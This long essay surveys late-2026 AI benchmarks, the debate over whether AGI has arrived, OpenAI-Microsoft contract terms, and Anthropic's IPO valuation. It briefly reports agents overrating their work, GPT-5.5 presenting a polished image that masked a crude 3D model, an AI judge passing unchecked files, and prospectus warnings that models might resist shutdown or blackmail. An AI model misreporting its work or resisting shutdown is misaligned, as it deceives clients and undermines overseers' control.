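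When the test launched in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5, from an earlier count that covered only 218 of the projects. Some of the improvement came from better software around the models, including a second agent that reviewed the work and sent it back for changes. The test has changed since its launch, but a sixfold increase is too large to attribute to the surrounding software alone without evidence.

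Even so, Fable 5 failed about five projects in six. In one, the client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's design was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were too crude for professional work. Fable 5 came out before Astra, so its score does not measure the best systems at the end of 2026. The choice of projects also affects the result. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involved dealing with people, which would probably be hard for agents, but also back-end programming, which agents do fairly well.

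Results on the Remote Labor Index don't fit METR's time horizon measure, which makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Agents did no worse on long projects than on short ones. They could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, tasks a skilled professional can do quickly. METR's 16-hour figure applies mainly to software, so it doesn't mean that AI can do two days of any office job.

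Newer models do better on a different set of professional tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests agents on 122 tasks from 55 sub-industries, all with results that a program can verify. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a model from autumn 2026, leads with a pass rate of 45.9%, only four tasks ahead of Astra at 42.6%. These pass rates are higher than those on the Remote Labor Index, but that doesn't necessarily show progress, because verifiable results leave out much of what a client cares about, such as whether an advertisement looks good.

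Conversation is a poor guide to these differences. On the website Arena, users compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. Claude Fable 5 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 are effectively tied in the late November rankings, with 1,504 and 1,503 points, as reproduced in ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 completed 15.8% of projects and Opus 4.6 completed 4.2%, though the software around the models differed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took first place in November on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several ability tests, but it was only eighth in Arena's votes. If users can barely tell these models apart in conversation, their impressions of a chatbot are a poor measure of how much work it can do.

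### The case that AGI has arrived

At Astra's launch on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left users to decide for themselves. Information Age quotes him as saying it is "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* reports that he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Neither Brockman nor Huang gave a standard that anyone could check. Both lead companies that benefit if people believe them, though that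 doesn't make them wrong.

In early 2026, well before Astra, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, with Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, made a more careful argument in Nature that existing language models already had general intelligence. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests with Jones.) They used a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. A person doesn't have to be perfect, know every field or make a revolutionary discovery to count as generally intelligent, so they considered it unfair to require these things of a machine.

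Chen and colleagues divide the evidence into three levels, according to Johnson's article for the University of California. A system at the Turing-test level can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. One at the expert level can win gold medals at academic olympiads, solve doctoral problems in several fields, and reason competently about practical matters. One at the superhuman level can make revolutionary discoveries. They think the leading models have passed the first two levels, and that people credit each other with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

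Their argument depends on judging machines by behaviour, as people judge each other. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, drew several objections to this. Tim Maudlin pointed out that a large enough lookup table could contain a suitable reply to every possible conversation, and nobody would call the table intelligent. The table would be larger than the visible universe, but he thinks this doesn't matter because the example only has to show that something can behave intelligently without being intelligent. He also argued that people and machines can reasonably be treated differently. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that the shop sells convincing imitations.

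The table example shows that behaviour doesn't define intelligence, but it doesn't show that language models resemble the table. The models are far too small to store a reply for every conversation, so they must be computing their answers in some more general way, and good results on unfamiliar problems suggest that this method works at least partly on new cases. Maudlin's fruit example is more useful because it supports testing machines on things their makers did not train them to imitate, as several of the tests above try to do.

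Will Conner objected that general intelligence may require a system to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them. Chen and colleagues accept that language models don't do this independently, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which would be intelligent even if it only answered questions. Conner thought this reply needed much more detail and argument. The disagreement matters a lot in practice because a system that only answers questions could pass many exams and still be unable to do a job.

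### Two reasons to say that it has not

ARC Prize does not regard Astra as AGI, despite the score of 99.9%. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI. The benchmark's games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Many real problems have none of these features. ARC Prize still considers Astra a major advance and is now looking for ways to test open-ended innovation.

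In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the remaining gap. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They adapted psychologists' tests for people to assess ten abilities drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which is based on a century of research into which mental abilities tend to go together. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

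| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

General knowledge and reading and writing, the abilities most obvious in a typed conversation, are among GPT-5's best. It gets 19 of the 20 points for them but only 38 of the 80 points for everything else. A user who judged GPT-5 by its conversation would probably expect a total much higher than 57 out of 100.

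The points are not equally hard to get and the equal weights are a choice, so GPT-5's score of 57% does not mean it was 57% of the way to AGI. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that an AI can collect points for speed even if it can't retain anything new. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90%, which sounds close to AGI, but it would forget every conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues would not call it AGI, because they require 100%.

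Chen and colleagues also compare machines with ordinary people, but they reach the opposite conclusion from Hendrycks and colleagues, mainly because the two groups treat gaps in ability differently. Chen and colleagues ask whether a system has enough breadth and depth overall, and allow for weaknesses because every person has some. Hendrycks and colleagues require it to match a well-educated adult in every ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) likewise points out that a system with uneven abilities can't pass the tests behind the Hendrycks score, however good its best abilities are.

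*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) suggests making such comparisons more precise by giving the same tests to AI systems and a sample of people, then showing where each system ranks among the people on ten mental faculties. One system might beat the median person on all ten, while another might reach the 99th percentile on most but fall below the median on memory. Readers could then apply their own definition of AGI to the results, although they would still have to agree on which faculties matter.

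### What critics think is missing

#### World models

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that language models lack a proper model of the world. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), his paper, proposes a system that predicts how its actions would change the world, then searches for actions that lead to a desired result. It would predict a simplified description of the world that leaves out unpredictable or irrelevant details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. Language models learn to predict words, and much of what people know about the physical world never appears in text. In September 2026 LeCun still held that language models were not a viable path to human-level intelligence, according to the French magazine Alliancy.

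Chen and colleagues reply that having a world model only requires being able to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. A chatbot that can explain what would happen to a glass if it fell on carpet instead of concrete passes this test. Ali Hasan objected on Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues don't answer the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a person producing good Chinese replies by following rules without understanding any Chinese. LeCun's objection is more practical than Searle's. He thinks systems without a suitable world model will fail at planning and acting, which researchers can test.

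Astra's play is evidence against a strong version of his view. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes recorded where objects were, how they interacted, and which changes to make and in what order. In a separate experiment, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program for finding routes, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked the program's predictions against what happened in the game. The program is a model of an environment that Astra uses for planning, whatever is going on inside Astra itself.

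It is less clear whether this ability extends to the physical world, where results vary and there is no time to stop and think between moves. The agents on the Remote Labor Index couldn't playtest real-time games, though Astra has since mastered turn-based ones. Robots are a more direct test. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That is impressive for a robot in a real factory, but sorting parts is one task in a controlled place, and LeCun's claim is about coping with places that nobody has prepared.

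#### Reliability

Marcus has argued for years that neural networks do well on problems similar to their training examples and fail unpredictably on others. He says they learn statistical associations where people often use explicit rules, so a model can answer a hard question correctly and then get an easy one wrong. He recommends combining neural networks with programs that handle rules and symbols directly.

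LeCun has made a mathematical argument about the same problem. If a model has a chance e of making a serious error at each step, and errors are independent and permanent, then

chance of finishing n steps without an error = (1 − e)^n

If errors are permanent, a 1% chance of error per step means the model completes 100 steps only 37% of the time. For a 50% chance of completing 1,000 steps, it would need an error rate below 0.07%. Agents now complete some long tasks because they can recover from many mistakes, for example by running their code, seeing that it fails and repairing it. METR's time horizons are mostly based on software, where this kind of recovery is easy.

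The evidence supports Marcus more strongly where mistakes are harder to detect. The Center for AI Safety found that agents on the Remote Labor Index tended to overrate their own work, so it added a second agent to review that work. For one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. The center also built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for the humans, partly because it often didn't open the files and check them properly.

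Chen and colleagues answer that people also have false memories and biases, yet nobody concludes from this that people aren't intelligent. That is a good reply to anyone who requires perfection, but a less convincing one to Marcus, because the kind of error matters as well as the number. One commenter on Daily Nous observed that a philosophy professor can usually say which of their own answers are shaky, whereas a language model's mistakes are harder to anticipate. An employer can plan around an assistant who is bad with figures more easily than around one who is usually excellent with them but occasionally invents some.

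Marcus may also be right about the remedy but wrong about how much would have to change. When Astra, a neural network, wrote programs to solve the maze game, it produced explicit rules for an ordinary computer to follow. This looks fairly similar to the combination he recommends, although here the language model wrote the rules itself. ARC Prize notes that the experiment's results reflect both the model and its tools.

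#### Skill and the ability to learn

François Chollet, who created the first ARC test and co-founded ARC Prize, distinguishes skill from intelligence. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that, with enough training data, developers can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a task. A chess program may beat every human after millions of practice games, but that is little evidence of how it would handle a new game. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills. ARC Prize accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can".

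This is why ARC-AGI-3 counts actions. A system that tries everything until something works may finish a game, but it will need far more actions than a person who has understood the rules. ARC Prize expected people to keep needing clearly fewer actions than AI, even after AI learned to finish the games. But at its highest reasoning setting, on the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

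Results from 2026 have weakened Chollet's criticism more than any other, since Astra did well on a measure designed to capture it. Some doubts remain, partly because the human participants had no scratch pad, while the harness kept a detailed record for Astra. Counting actions in a game also leaves out all the learning that came before it. Elisa Freschi made this point about language on Daily Nous, arguing that children learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the text that a model needs. Chen and colleagues think the amount of learning needed doesn't matter, because a chess master who trained for ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.

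Their chess example works for judging how good a system is now, but not for Chollet's question of how well it will handle something new, since the player who took one year will probably also learn the next game faster. To make a fair comparison, researchers would have to decide how much of a person's childhood, or even evolution, to count as training, and nobody has a good way to do that.

#### Continual learning, memory and consistency

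Demis Hassabis has argued that current systems can't keep learning after release, and that they are inconsistent, performing very well at some things and poorly at others. A new employee who is corrected in the first week, by contrast, will usually still remember the correction in the tenth. A chatbot's model doesn't change with use, so the chatbot depends on its software to supply the correction again.

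The Hendrycks score supports Hassabis on memory. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories, the only one of the ten abilities on which both did. The tests include recalling the gist of a story later and applying a correction in later sessions without a reminder. Reynolds argues that developers hide the weakness by letting models take very long inputs, or by having software look up old notes and paste them in.

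If the software does this well enough, it may not matter to a user whether the model itself has changed. The best evidence for this reply is ARC-AGI-3, where Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when the harness kept its reasoning, with no change to the model. Ordinary software can therefore supply much of the memory that a single task requires. ARC Prize nevertheless thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes.

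Notes are better for storing facts than skills. An agent can look up a client's preferred font, but a person who had to relearn driving every morning from their own notes would never drive well. The games don't test for this limitation, because each is short enough that a record of the whole attempt is useful. A better test would give an agent the same kind of work for several months and measure whether it improved as a new employee does.

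The 2026 results mostly support Hassabis's view on consistency. The models that do best in mathematics and coding still produce work below a professional standard on many design projects, and a project's length doesn't predict whether they will succeed. But the low scores have risen quickly. GPT-4 scored zero out of ten for reasoning about new problems in 2023, and GPT-5 scored seven in 2025, so a weakness in one year's models may not last.

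David Duffy, another commenter on Daily Nous, compared language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that can leave them unable to remember recent conversations. He didn't think this deficit meant they lacked general intelligence. That seems right, and it counts against treating memory as essential to intelligence. But a person who couldn't form new memories would struggle to learn most jobs, so the same deficit could keep a system from meeting a work-based definition of AGI.

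## What investors were promised and what they are paying for

Investors have had to value AI companies while researchers still disagree about what the systems can do. OpenAI's early terms didn't make this easier. Its charter commits it to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and the company capped the profits its earliest investors could receive. For years it also warned investors that they would be wise to think of their money as a donation, since it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI.

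### AGI as a contract term

Microsoft nevertheless became OpenAI's main backer. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording of their agreements. In July 2019 OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology, which were much of what it had paid for.

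The two companies therefore needed a way to decide whether AGI existed, and the charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" was too vague. In December 2024 the news site The Information, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors, described an undisclosed agreement from 2023. Under that agreement, AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

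This definition measures earnings, so a chatbot with enough subscribers could meet it without becoming more intelligent, and a machine that matched Einstein would fail it if it earned nothing. But it protected Microsoft, which would keep its rights until OpenAI could at least afford to pay investors in full.

In October 2025 the companies changed the terms to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI. But OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods then or in 2030, whichever came first. The terms therefore gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a financial reason to want a strict panel.

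That arrangement lasted six months. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) published in April, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress" and up to a total cap. Willison takes this phrase to mean that the AGI clause has ended, and The Decoder also reports this. So when Greg Brockman said in September that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, the companies' published terms no longer depended on whether he was right. Microsoft now benefits mainly as a large shareholder, whether OpenAI's profits come from AGI or from ordinary subscriptions.

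### What Anthropic told the public

To sell shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO), a company must publish a prospectus describing its finances, plans and risks. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so companies are usually more careful there than in interviews. Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026 and listed its shares in November. OpenAI submitted a confidential draft in June but now plans to list in the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026).

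According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic argued in a draft that AI could reshape the world economy more profoundly than industrialisation, electricity and the internet did. Anthropic's prospectus also cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI will have a total economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031. Anthropic thinks that figure is probably too low, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, which gives last year's world output as $118 trillion.

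Anthropic's business plan resembles a plan for AGI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the core of the plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

Anthropic is much more cautious about whether the plan will work. It told investors that much of its evidence on how fast AI is accelerating its research comes from lagging indicators, and that its ability to forecast the pace is limited, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’*. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) points out that the company also does not promise to achieve its stated purpose of developing AI for the benefit of humanity.

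Anthropic's investors are not buying control either, because a single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on normal matters, however many shares the public owns. If the company built AGI, its founders and the trust that elects most of its directors would decide how to weigh profit against other concerns.

### Valuations, revenue and spending

Anthropic's valuation has risen faster than OpenAI's. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) gives a valuation of $300 billion from a funding round in December 2025. By June 2026 it was $965 billion, and the IPO price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion in October 2025, judging by Microsoft's statement that its 27% stake was worth $135 billion. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, when it raised $122 billion.

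The table compares the two companies in late 2026. Anthropic's valuation is a market price, while OpenAI's comes from a private funding round. All the OpenAI figures and Anthropic's third-quarter figures come from press reports.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation, around 1 December | $1.4 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Revenue, third quarter | $16.8 billion | About $10 billion |
| Operating loss, latest quarter, counting pay in shares | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
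| Valuation ÷ (quarterly revenue × 4) | 21 | 31 |

Reports differ on how far OpenAI's funding round has got. Exame, citing the Financial Times, reported on 1 December that the company was still struggling to complete a round of up to $20 billion. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, citing CNBC's unnamed sources, reports that OpenAI has raised $15 billion at the same $1.25 trillion valuation.

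Even Anthropic's public valuation depends on which shares one counts. At the end of its first day of trading, the company was worth about $1.3 trillion counting only existing shares, or $1.8 trillion including those it may have to issue later, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

#### Run rates and losses

News reports often give a company's run rate, which scales up recent revenue to a full year. For a fast-growing company, this is far above what it has earned over the past year. OpenAI told investors to expect revenue of $35 billion in 2026. Its third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion comes to about $40 billion a year. The Paypers cites one of Reuters' unnamed sources as saying that OpenAI had put its run rate at $50 billion. All three figures can be correct because they describe different periods.

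Anthropic's run rate was $4 billion in July 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and $47 billion in late May 2026. Its actual revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The 2025 revenue figure is more reliable because auditors normally check the annual figures in an American prospectus but not the half-year ones.

Reported losses can also be misleading. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge. The company had raised money partly through notes that investors could convert into shares. The notes rose in value along with the company, and accounting rules treated the increase as a loss even though no cash left the company. Excluding that charge and some other items, Anthropic made an operating profit of $1.6 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant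 Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

#### Spending on computing power

The companies have also promised to spend heavily on computing power. Anthropic has committed about $450 billion to cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly in contracts it can't cancel, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. Thezvi estimates Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft.

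Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is more than half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. If revenue stopped growing, the company would soon struggle to pay for everything it has ordered.

### Is ordinary growth enough?

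In June 2026 Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, a note for the research firm PitchBook, calculated what would justify the $965 billion valuation. Anthropic would need free cash flow of $120 billion to $135 billion in 2030, meaning cash left over after operating costs, taxes and investment. Rolfes assumed that investors want a return of 12% a year and that the cash flow eventually grows by 3% a year. At the top of the range, the calculation is roughly:

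value in 2030 = $135 billion × 1.03 ÷ (0.12 − 0.03) = $1,545 billion

value in 2026 = $1,545 billion ÷ 1.12^4 = $982 billion

To produce that much cash, Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. The lower figure is about seven times the run rate it expected at the end of June. Rolfes notes that no software company has sustained this pace of growth at such a scale. At the December valuation of $1.4 trillion, Anthropic would need about $500 billion to $650 billion in revenue under the same assumptions.

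AGI does not appear in this calculation. Even $650 billion is only about 0.6% of the world's present output, and Anthropic already has a substantial business. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was roughly 14 times that of a year earlier, and by June more than 1,000 companies were each paying it over $1 million a year. It had also spent little of its investors' money. It had raised $141.1 billion and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. On this reading, investors are paying for a software company that is growing very fast.

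But the growth has to continue for years, and profit margins have to improve. Rolfes's middle scenario valued Anthropic at $550 billion to $875 billion, less than investors were already paying in June. Only the optimistic scenario, at $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion, covers the December price. It assumes that Anthropic keeps at least 55 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying the direct costs of its service, compared with about 44 cents in the second quarter. These scenarios are from June, and third-quarter revenue would probably raise the valuations somewhat.

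Some of the revenue may also be less secure than it appears. When a cloud company resells Claude, Anthropic counts everything the customer pays as revenue, including the reseller's share. Rolfes thinks that Amazon and Google, both large shareholders, may account for 15% to 30% of Anthropic's revenue. The economist Torsten Slok, quoted by the Los Angeles Times, says AI has brought no financial payoff to American companies outside the technology industry. If that doesn't change, customers will eventually have to question spending so much on it.

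The ordinary reading is harder to defend for OpenAI, which spends far more than it earns. It forecasts that revenue will triple from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027, and it has to reduce its losses at the same time. Investors have noticed these difficulties, and OpenAI has lowered both the $30 billion it sought in September and the valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. This doesn't show that investors have stopped believing in AGI, because someone who expected AGI next year might still prefer to invest in Anthropic.

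The alternative reading is that slightly better chatbots won't bring in half a trillion dollars of revenue. To earn that much, Anthropic would probably have to sell agents that do a large part of the world's office work with little supervision, which sounds fairly close to AGI. Anthropic compares its product with electricity in its prospectus, which supports this reading, since a company that expected to grow by selling better office software wouldn't need that comparison.

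However, an agent could earn this much and still fail most of the definitions of AGI in use. If it did half of all programming and nothing else, it would not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, let alone Hassabis's. The prices seem to depend on far more automation than companies have achieved so far, but not clearly on AGI.

### What chance of AGI does a price imply?

A simple calculation shows what investors would have to believe if ordinary business did not justify the price. As an illustration, suppose a company's ordinary business is worth $0.7 trillion, but the company would be worth $10 trillion if it built AGI. If p is the probability that it does, a fair price is:

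price = (1 − p) × 0.7 + p × 10

At a price of $1.4 trillion, p = (1.4 − 0.7) ÷ (10 − 0.7), or about 7.5%. Investors could pay that price even if they thought AGI was very unlikely.

The $0.7 trillion figure is close to the middle of Rolfes's middle scenario for Anthropic, but the $10 trillion figure is invented. The table shows the probability that the same $1.4 trillion price implies under other assumptions.

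| Value of the ordinary business | Worth $3 trillion with AGI | Worth $10 trillion with AGI | Worth $30 trillion with AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 trillion | 42% | 12% | 4% |
| $0.7 trillion | 30% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| $1.1 trillion | 16% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| $1.4 trillion | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The implied probability ranges from 0% to 42%, and nobody knows which row or column is right. It also depends on timing. If the company would take six years to be worth $10 trillion, and investors want a 12% annual return, that future value is worth about $5.1 trillion today, which raises the implied probability from 7.5% to about 16%.

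The 7.5% also covers only the case in which this company builds AGI and its shareholders keep the gains. A rival might build it first, or a government might take most of the profit. If investors think that AGI, once it arrives, has a 30% chance of enriching this company's shareholders, then 7.5% for the company implies a 25% chance of AGI in general (0.075 ÷ 0.30).

Prices also move too much to reflect a steady belief about AGI. According to The Paypers, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion in early October. They lowered their estimates to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances, and some considered $1.1 trillion after technology shares fell in early November. If the other two assumptions stayed at $0.7 trillion and $10 trillion, the implied probability would have fallen from 14% to about 4% in little more than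 a month. Investors more likely changed their minds about ordinary profits or became nervous.

Some buyers have no view on AGI. Funds that track a share index have to buy whatever is in it, and they may buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year, according to an estimate in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Lukas Muehlbauer, an analyst at the research firm IPOX, told the newspaper that others may just not want to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company.

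### The argument over a bubble

In a bubble, people pay more for an asset than its likely earnings justify, often because they expect to sell it for even more. Anthropic's first day of trading showed some signs of one. The shares opened 34% above the IPO price, reached $115 and closed at $97.17. But the Nasdaq, where many technology companies list their shares, had fallen more than 11% since early October, so investors were not buying every AI stock.

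Janice Quek, an analyst at the research firm CFRA, told WGCU that many people were worried about a bubble, how companies were financing AI, and whether the spending would pay off. One worry is debt, because companies have borrowed heavily to build data centres. Another is circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all bought Anthropic shares in a $26 billion private sale alongside the IPO, and Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $31 billion on Microsoft's. Deals like these can make demand look stronger than it is, and if one company gets into trouble, the others lose a customer and an investment.

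Anthropic's accounts are evidence against the most pessimistic version of this argument. The company still has most of the cash it raised, so it isn't paying its bills mainly with its suppliers' money. The argument applies better to OpenAI, which has to keep raising money to cover its losses.

Investors in very large IPOs have reason to be careful. The bank Truist studied 32 of the biggest and found that more than half fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year of trading, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Some of those shares may have recovered, and most of the companies had nothing to do with AI. But the finding suggests that a crash in Anthropic's share price would be fairly normal and weak evidence about AGI.

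Analysts disagreed about how much the IPO could show about AI. Jake Behan of the investment firm Direxion called the week of the IPO, when Nvidia also reported earnings, "a referendum on AI". Sam Grelck of Truist said he wouldn't treat the IPO as a verdict on AI, only as another indication of investors' appetite. Grelck's view seems more reasonable, since whether AI shares are in a bubble is a separate question from whether AGI will arrive. Many British investors lost money on railway shares in the 1840s, but the railways went on to transform the country. AI companies could build AGI after their share prices collapsed, or they could justify their prices with ordinary products and never build it.

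### Are AGI forecasts marketing?

People who run AI companies benefit when investors expect AGI soon, so critics have suggested that these executives' forecasts are a way of raising money. Warnings that AI might end the world can serve the same purpose, because they imply that the technology is powerful. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing".

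The timing of AI companies' claims sometimes looks suspicious. Anthropic submitted its confidential draft prospectus on 1 June 2026 and three days later published *When AI Builds Itself*, which presented evidence that Claude was speeding up its own development and made a case for pausing AI (itbb, *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*). In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Anthropic published its prospectus the following month. OpenAI welcomed people to "the AGI era" on 3 September, and by the middle of the month it was seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion from investors who had offered $1.2 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*).

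These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because both companies spent much of 2026 raising money or preparing to, so almost anything their leaders said would have come shortly before or after a deal. OpenAI also had new things to talk about in September, because it had just released GPT-6 Astra.

The prospectus is a better test, because Anthropic used it to ask the public for money and should have emphasized the danger there if frightening people sold shares. Anthropic gave 93 pages to risks, compared with 38 in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns an AI company, and warned that its models might resist being shut down or resort to blackmail. But Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks, which helps protect them from lawsuits. thezvi thinks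 that Anthropic played down the danger to sound like a normal company, which would also be a way of selling shares, but the opposite of doom marketing.

Some other evidence also fits the marketing explanation badly. Altman hardly mentioned AGI in his April 2026 statement of principles, weeks before OpenAI submitted its draft prospectus. Hassabis also thinks AGI is close, but his laboratory belongs to Google, so he doesn't have to persuade outside investors to fund it. He still has a commercial interest, since Google sells AI too.

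Researchers could test the claim properly by collecting every dated AGI forecast from company leaders and checking whether the predicted time to AGI gets shorter in the months before a funding round. They would also need forecasts from the same months by people with no money at stake, because a real advance in AI could both shorten everyone's predictions and attract investors.

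## What bond and share prices say about belief in AGI

The share price of an AI company reflects investors' guesses about AGI, but also about competition, costs and each other's moods. Government bonds avoid some of these problems because they pay the same amount whichever company wins. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets at the current price, so it falls when the price rises. Economists have used yields to work out whether investors expect AI to change the whole economy.

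### Why AGI should raise interest rates

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) would be high if investors expected "transformative AI". They consider two versions, one in which AI makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year and one in which it causes human extinction.

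Someone who expects AI to make them ten times richer by 2045 has little reason to save for that year, because an extra $1,000 will matter much less to them then than it does now. They would rather spend the money, or even borrow. Someone who expects AI to kill them by 2045 has no reason to save for that year either. If enough people think in either way, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to attract lenders. Rates therefore rise even if investors disagree about whether AI will make them rich or kill them.

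In a standard model of saving, the relation is:

real rate = impatience + annual risk of catastrophe + (risk aversion × expected growth) − ½ × (risk aversion)² × variance of growth

Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending next year, all else equal. The annual risk of catastrophe is the chance in a given year of an event that makes savings worthless. Expected growth refers to consumption per person. Risk aversion measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar if risk aversion is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if risk aversion is 2.

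The last term covers uncertainty. People save more when the future is unpredictable, in case it turns out badly, and this lowers interest rates. Suppose risk aversion is 2 and the standard deviation of growth is ten percentage points, so growth could easily be ten points above or below what people expect. That uncertainty lowers the real rate by two points (½ × 2² × 0.1²), as much as a one-point fall in expected growth would.

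Chow and colleagues give an example with no uncertainty, impatience of 1% and risk aversion of 1. Growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, close to what rich countries were paying when the paper was written. Growth of 30% gives a rate of 31%. With 1% growth and a 10% annual risk of extinction, the same formula gives 12%.

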